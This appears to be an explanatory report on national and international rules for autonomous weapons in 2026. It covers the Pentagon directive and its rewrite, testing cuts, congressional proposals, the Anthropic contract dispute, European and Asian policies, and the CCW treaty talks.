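In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it for those that did. Tan takes the policy to mean that US forces have no authorised, fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary, though the Pentagon has not said so directly.

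A maker can avoid the review by leaving out the autonomous mode. Anduril's Altius drone can find and track targets by itself, but an operator must still approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Tan cites. If the drone has no other mode, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. Adding an autonomous mode might take only a software update. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without the senior officials' approval, but an outsider could not tell by looking at the drone whether anyone had made it.

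In another difficult case from Tan, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The commander chose that formation, so the swarm began as a semi-autonomous weapon. If it searches the area for individual tanks, it has to identify which ones belonged to the formation without human input, and the directive doesn't make clear whether this is allowed.

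Software that recommends targets to people also doesn't need the senior review, because the directive covers only weapons. In 2026, on the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, cite technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that the Maven targeting system had used old information. The site was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. An officer could approve such a strike, as the directive intends, without knowing that the building had become a school.

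CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should therefore treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap but make the review much bigger, since one program can supply targets to many different weapons.

### An overdue rewrite

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is dated 5 June, so the 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new directive by early December. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of one before the public does.

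The order states that earlier administrations slowed the military's use of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It cancels President Joe Biden's memorandum on AI and national security.

A new directive could still be stricter in some respects. The order calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and gives officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods. It also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which would help if reviewers looked for failures as well as delays. Tan hopes the update will specify how precisely a commander must define a group of targets.

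The Pentagon's other recent changes aim mainly at speed. In July, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) calls this "new oversight", but a manager whose job is to deliver drones is not an independent check on them. At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to deal with a purchasing system that isn't keeping pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memo issued two months later sets near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November, Hegseth also moved to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth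 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Faster approval makes good sense for a weapon that defends a base against drones, because its targets are machines and waiting leaves soldiers exposed. The case for faster approval is weaker for weapons that search for targets where civilians live.

### Fewer people to apply the rules

The directive relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to judge whether autonomous weapons have passed realistic tests. Congress created the office in 1983, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 46. He said this would remove duplicated work and get weapons to troops faster. The Pentagon then requested two-thirds less money for the office in its 2027 budget, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves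 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

In early 2025, the Pentagon also began dismantling its work on preventing civilian deaths. Hegseth's predecessor, Lloyd Austin, had set up a centre to study how strikes go wrong and placed advisers at the military commands. Congress had required the centre by law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it alone, but could remove most of its staff. Some of these staff helped commanders identify schools and hospitals near a target, a check that matters more when software proposes targets faster than people can research them.

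The directive's text did not change in either case. Officials can still give a weapon every required approval, but they will have less independent evidence when they do.

### What the Senate proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a set of rules for autonomous weapons as part of the yearly defence policy bill. The rules would put the senior review into law, so that a future secretary could not drop it without Congress. They would also explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, a phrase that the directive has used for years without a clear definition. The Arms Control Association lists the main requirements:

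- Operators can supervise the weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it fails.
- The weapon gives its operators enough information to monitor it.
- The military keeps records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- The Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

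Two of these rules would be hard to apply to the drones now used in Ukraine. A jammed drone would need some way to stop without its operator, such as a timer or a boundary it can't cross. A loitering munition would have trouble keeping records, because its explosion usually destroys them. The Pentagon would have to decide whether such weapons break the rules or a record of the launch is enough.

In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. The Republican majority accepted the rules, and most of the wording came from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Coons also helps write the Senate's defence budget, so he has a say in how much is spent on the drones he proposed limiting.

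O'Shaughnessy and Oyer give more of the credit to Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, whose amendment would write Directive 3000.09 into law. They point out that the amendment would effectively override Trump's order to rewrite the directive. The amendment would presumably also preserve the directive's weaknesses, including the exemptions and the waiver, unless Congress changed them. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and what he saw as the administration's lack of openness about the war with Iran.

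### What survived in December

In October the Center for American Progress urged members of Congress to keep strong rules in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise on 8 December. It authorises $1.15 trillion and leaves out the extra $350 billion that the White House wanted, according to *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026). That $350 billion included most of the money requested for DAWG.

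The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on testing, on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed boats. Human judgement and the senior review appear in no heading in its parts on procurement and research. The Senate's rules have therefore survived only if the negotiators put them in a later part. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and Trump had to sign it.

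Even without the Senate's rules, Congress has some ways to check the Pentagon. A 2024 law requires regular reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members can also put pressure on officials. For example, the Senate's version of the FY2027 NDAA restricted some officials' travel until they met set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Reports can reveal a problem and travel restrictions can speed up an answer, but neither can stop a weapon as withholding a required signature can.

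### The European Defence Fund's refusal

The European Union limits military autonomy through its funding rules. The 2021 law that set up the European Defence Fund excludes projects to develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over "selection and engagement decisions" when "carrying out strikes against humans". Applicants assess the ethics of their own proposals, and the European Commission then checks the proposals with independent experts.

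The law doesn't define meaningful human control, and it requires only the *possibility* of control. A drone with an approval button could qualify even if its future owner planned to disable the button. The law also leaves unclear whether attacking a truck with a driver inside counts as a strike against humans. The exclusion makes an exception for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. This is sensible for stopping missiles, but it gives applicants a reason to describe their projects as defensive.

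The Fund also pays only for research and development. If it helps a company build a drone that requires approval before each attack, a member state could later buy the drone and pay for a software update that removes that requirement. Neither the Fund's law nor the EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, would prevent this.

The Fund spends about 1 billion euros a year. Germany plans to spend about 10 billion euros on drones over the coming years, under its own rules. The exclusion can still influence what companies design, since they often hope to sell the same drone to several governments. It has remained in the law throughout the war in Ukraine, but the Fund's current budget ends in 2027, so EU lawmakers will have to decide whether to renew the exclusion.

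### British, Japanese and South Korean policies

The three countries differ mostly in how much of the decision they have written down:

| Country | Main public policy | What it limits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A 2022 policy and a 2024 directive on military AI | Weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" | The government has declined to define an autonomous weapon |
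| Japan | Defence ministry guidelines from June 2025 | Development of lethal weapons that work without human involvement | They deal with research and development, not with every purchase |
| South Korea | No public review as detailed as the Pentagon's, it seems | Depends on military orders and general law | The AI Basic Act exempts AI used only for defence |

The British phrase resembles the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because both let officials accept less human involvement in some situations than in others. In 2023, a House of Lords committee asked the government to define autonomous weapons. The government refused, arguing in part that a definition could quickly go out of date. British spending on autonomous systems has since grown to more than £4 billion over the current parliament, while the policy has stayed much the same.

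Japan's guidelines are more specific about procedure. Officials first sort projects by risk. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. The legal and policy review stops any project that would break international law or kill without human involvement. Reviewers can reject a Japanese design before engineers build it. But Japan planned to import most of the first drones for its SHIELD coastal defence plan, and their software would already be written, so the ministry would need to put its conditions in the purchase contract.

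The South Korean government is sending the armed forces some of the robots it buys through a civil programme. A robot that both a shipyard and the army use may still come under the AI Basic Act, which exempts only AI made solely for defence. A drone built for the army would be exempt, so the defence ministry and the officers using the weapon would mainly decide how much autonomy to allow.

### Anthropic refuses

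Suppliers can also set limits, because modern armies buy much of their AI from private companies. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model the US government authorised for classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States.

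In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Arms Control Association). Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions. In February and March the government began replacing Claude, cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which restricts Pentagon contractors' use of Claude in military work.

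Anthropic argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that it should not have to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. It offered to help the Pentagon research ways to make such systems more reliable. It also said that, to its knowledge, the two restrictions had never affected a government mission.

The Pentagon replied that the law and elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. It also worried that a supplier could interfere with a model that soldiers were relying on. Officials said they did not want to use AI for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that Anthropic's restrictions were therefore unnecessary.

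Each side has a good point. A company's executives are not accountable to voters, and a supplier that can refuse autonomous weapons could also refuse something that most people think is necessary. But the Pentagon's reassurance depended partly on Directive 3000.09, and three months later Trump ordered the department to rewrite it. A contract term would have remained in force even if the directive changed.

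The Pentagon could also have bought another company's model without penalising Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The agreement's published terms ruled out using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit will therefore shrink if Pentagon policy requires less human control.

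### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws against it. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one designation unlawful. She called it "arbitrary and capricious" and said it was retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, according to *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next step. Both decisions can stand because they concern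 different laws, so the company remains without its Pentagon business despite winning one of the cases.

Trump's June order makes refusal riskier for other suppliers. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and to make sure no supplier can disable or change a model without the government's approval. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that this came from the Anthropic dispute. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June.

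Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A start-up that sells only drones would go out of business if it lost the Pentagon as a customer. The refusal also had little effect on drones, since most of them recognise targets with small programs that run on cheap onboard computers. Large language models such as Claude are more useful for planning operations and sorting intelligence, and an army can build an autonomous drone without Claude.

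### Did the money weaken these limits?

The order of events in the United States gives only partial support to the idea that investment weakened oversight:

| Date | Money | Rules and staff |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | | The Pentagon updates the directive and keeps the senior review |
| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces Replicator | |
| May 2025 | | Hegseth cuts the test office's staff by half |
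| July 2025 | Congress provides billions for uncrewed boats and small drones | |
| January 2026 | | Hegseth demands "any lawful use" from AI suppliers |
| April 2026 | The Pentagon requests $54.6 billion for DAWG | |
| June 2026 | | Trump orders a new directive |

The test office lost its staff before Congress provided the 2025 money, but the bill was already pending and officials could expect it to pass. The supplier rule and the order for a new directive came after the money, so it could have influenced them.

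Officials cited speed, foreign rivals and control over suppliers as reasons for changing the rules. None said the change was needed to protect an investment. The wish to field autonomous weapons quickly probably led to both the budget request and the looser rules, which would explain why they came so close together.

Comparing the regions also suggests that money was not the main cause. Japan published its guidelines while its budget for uncrewed systems was growing, and Europe kept its exclusion through the largest rise in European defence spending in decades. The United States differed in having a new administration in January 2025 that was removing rules in many fields. The comparison is limited, though, because Europe and Japan have fewer weapons that could work without an operator, and so may have had less reason to loosen their rules so far.

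The Pentagon's budget request may even have encouraged the Senate's attempt to tighten the rules, because members pay more attention to a weapon when they are asked for billions to buy it. The war in Iran and the Anthropic dispute were also in the news that spring, so it is hard to say how much the request contributed.

### What more money could buy

Supporters of higher spending can reply that it also pays for testing and review, and that a poor programme often skips both. The cost of proper testing shows why this matters. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a thousand, testers need enough faultless trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

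0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* is about 3,000

If each trial costs $2,000, the 3,000 trials for one version of the software cost $6 million. A maker that updates the software every month would need $72 million a year. Testing a single type of drone would then use up the $174 million that Congress set aside for an autonomous weapons proving ground in less than two and a half years. Simulations can replace many of the flights, but testers first have to show that the simulations match what happens outdoors.

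With a small budget, the Pentagon would have to test its drones less or update them less often, and in a war it would probably test less. The compromise defence bill has sections on regional test hubs, flight corridors for small drones and a shared store of test results, all of which could make trials cheaper. Trump's order also calls for a test range for military AI if Congress pays for it.

Someone still has to decide whether 3,000 trials are enough and whether a monthly update has changed the drone enough to require a new review. A programme's managers have deadlines, which give them a reason to refuse another round of testing. The operational test office has no such reason, but it now has half as many staff.

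## Can an international agreement limit autonomous weapons?

An international agreement could limit some autonomous weapons, but several of the governments that build them oppose binding rules. The United States, the biggest spender, opposes them, while Germany, which plans to spend 10 billion euros on drones, wanted to start negotiating a treaty. In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave their experts two more years to write an "instrument" on these weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

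### Why one state can stop the CCW

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 as a framework treaty. All its restrictions are in separate protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and each member chooses which protocols to join. To add a protocol, the members first have to agree on a mandate that sets out what a group of experts will write and by when. They then have to agree on the finished text, which binds only the states that ratify it.

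All of these decisions need consensus, so a single objection blocks them. Suppose each of the 128 members is 99% likely to accept a proposal and decides independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is then 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments follow their allies, so this is only an illustration, but it explains why a chair who wants an agreement keeps cutting whatever any member dislikes.

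A member can also delay a meeting before discussion of weapons begins. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules for that year's meeting only if the others restricted observers, so the members met informally. A dispute over observers also disrupted the first day of the November 2026 conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

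The consensus rule has a big advantage: it helps keep the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel in the CCW, because the other members can't outvote them. Any protocol that passed would have the consent of the countries most likely to use the weapons. But the members last adopted a protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded bombs and shells after a war, and last restricted a type of weapon in 1996.

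### What the experts had already agreed

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, told the members that the latest round of expert talks had "disappointed us deeply". In 2023 the members gave the experts a new mandate to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

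Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, more than 70 countries were ready, 66 of them CCW members, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* calls the report the first global accord on autonomous weapons, but the text is not binding. It defines the weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that it does not go far enough on weapons designed to attack people directly.

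### The last night in Geneva

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), on 16–20 November, to order negotiations on a binding protocol. They proposed 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible, proposed 30 days over two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

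Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the number of firm supporters is probably lower.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording then got weaker in stages. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and parts of his account are second-hand because delegates were meeting behind closed doors.

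| When | Main wording on the table |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
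| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The conference adopted the final version of the mandate. The experts will work on the text of an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate because the experts now have to write the instrument itself, not just its elements. But any member can still reject what they write. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

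### Who blocked the stronger text?

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia, as does a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Jurist blames the United States as well. A Swissinfo extract in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) singles out the United States "among others".

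Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry acknowledged that most states had asked for a binding instrument. The ministry explained that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for one impossible. It did not name the states that objected, although it was well placed to know because Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference.

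These accounts are consistent if both countries weakened the text and Russia made the final objections. Løvold writes that Russia rejected "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" during the night, and that its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. On Friday Russia had repeatedly taken the floor to object, and Russian and US delegates had gathered around the chair, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 text alone, because under consensus a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another objects.

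The two governments also gave somewhat different reasons. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote that law with human decisions in mind, not automated ones.

### Do bigger spenders resist more?

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, so South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU's members voted for it, abstained or didn't vote. A vote in favour committed a country to little, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding and "instrument" can mean almost any kind of agreement.

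In the CCW, France and Germany have argued for years that states should ban weapons that work entirely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. In October 2026, they and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The United Kingdom did not join them and has long considered existing law sufficient.

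Japan and South Korea have been closer to the United States' position. In 2023 both countries joined the United States, the United Kingdom and three others in proposing draft articles based on existing law. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that work without human involvement, and it wants to agree on rules within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. South Korea has put more effort into voluntary principles and hosted a summit on them in Seoul in 2024.

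| Country | Position on binding rules | Planned or requested military spending on drones and autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes them | $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026 |
| Japan | Wants rules agreed by consensus | About $1.9 billion for fiscal 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Considers existing law sufficient | At least $1.1 billion a year |
| France | Wants negotiations | About $0.8 billion a year |
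| Germany | Wants negotiations | 10 billion euros, with no end date |
| South Korea | Has mostly promoted voluntary principles | No overall figure |

The United States, the biggest spender, resists most, and France, with the smallest yearly figure in the table, wants negotiations. Germany doesn't fit the pattern. Even spread over ten years, its 10 billion euros would come to about $1.15 billion a year, more than France spends and roughly as much as the United Kingdom. Belarus and North Korea also voted no, though their budgets are tiny compared with the Pentagon's.

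The pattern also doesn't hold over time. The United States was already spending billions on autonomous weapons when it voted for General Assembly resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024. It voted against such resolutions in 2025 and 2026, after a new president had taken office. The resolutions had also become more demanding, since the 2023 one mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views.

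Within Europe, fear of Russia may explain how countries voted better than budgets do. Poland, Romania, the three Baltic states and Ukraine all abstained in the committee vote in 2024. Ukraine was relying on drones to defend itself, and the others are on NATO's eastern edge.

### Could anyone verify a treaty?

A treaty would be harder to change than a national policy. Trump could order a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but a government usually has to give the other members months of notice before it leaves a treaty. In the earlier arms-race calculations, two rivals also had less to gain from cheating if each could detect it quickly.

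Violations are difficult to detect because autonomy depends largely on software, but inspectors could check some of it. A country could declare which version its drones use, and inspectors could compare that version's digital fingerprint with that of the code in randomly chosen drones. If 5% of the drones contained something else, a sample of 60 would have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing all of them. A small team could therefore check a large stock. But the army could install another version after the inspection, or keep some drones hidden. Somebody would also have to study the declared version to check that it complies, and few armies would show a rival how their weapons recognise targets.

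Evidence from actual attacks may be more useful, as it was in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require armies to keep a protected record of who launched each weapon, what they told it to attack and whether anyone approved the strike. The record would have to be stored on the operator's equipment to survive the explosion. Investigators could ask for it after civilians died, though a guilty government might refuse to provide it.

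Governments can also agree on a ban without inspections, but some countries may sign it and cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme.

### A narrow ban or a broad one?

The Red Cross has proposed rules that would avoid some of the arguments over definitions. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't predict well enough. For all others, they would limit the targets, area and duration of an attack. Under these rules, Ukraine might still be able to use Hornets against fuel trucks, but not against soldiers on foot. The rules are easier to explain to a soldier than a general duty of "meaningful human control". However, the truck's driver is a difficult case, as under the European Defence Fund's exclusion.

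A narrow agreement could also make everything outside it look acceptable. Reaching Critical Will sees this risk in the word "lethal", which could leave other autonomous weapons unregulated if it stays in the text, as some states want. It points out that states refused to take that risk with anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

Rivals who refuse to join are a bigger problem for Europe than for countries far from a war. If Russia refused, for example, Poland would give up weapons that Russia kept. Negotiators could have the treaty take effect only once named rivals have ratified it, but then any one of them could block it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

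### Blinding lasers and landmines

CCW members have banned a new weapon before. In 1995 they agreed by consensus to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, when no army had yet used them widely. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same autumn. The protocol has no inspectors, but blinding lasers have not become a common weapon.

Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding laser weapons. It prohibits only one use of lasers, so armies can still use them to measure distances, guide bombs and disable cameras. Soldiers also had other ways to stop an enemy. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in many kinds of weapon, and Russia and Ukraine already rely on it.

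The landmine treaty is the main precedent for negotiating outside the CCW. In May 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on mines but failed to ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons should now leave the CCW process too. If all 98 states in the campaign's count belonged to the CCW, they would be 77% of its members.

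Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany joined the landmine treaty, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and South Korea did not join. Even so, the United States used very few mines in the following decades, which suggests that a treaty can influence a government that hasn't signed it.

Support for the landmine treaty weakened when members felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members even faster, because a country that leaves the landmine treaty has to build new mines, while one that leaves an autonomous weapons treaty might only need to install software on drones it already has. The campaign against landmines could also point to thousands of known victims every year, whereas there are few confirmed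 deaths from weapons that chose their own targets.

Treaties can also affect investors. More than 100 states have joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, another treaty made outside the CCW, and many banks and pension funds stopped investing in companies that make the weapons. The United States never joined, yet the last US manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because orders had fallen. Investors in drone companies might come under similar pressure, but they would first have to find out which drones have an autonomous mode.

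### What the United States and China said

The United States and China have discussed something much narrower than a treaty. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that both countries wanted "joint guardrails" on AI, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to Voice of America in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). In 2024, by contrast, both governments published their agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording would also leave room for disagreement, because the person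 "involved" could be someone who approves every strike or someone who only launches the drone.
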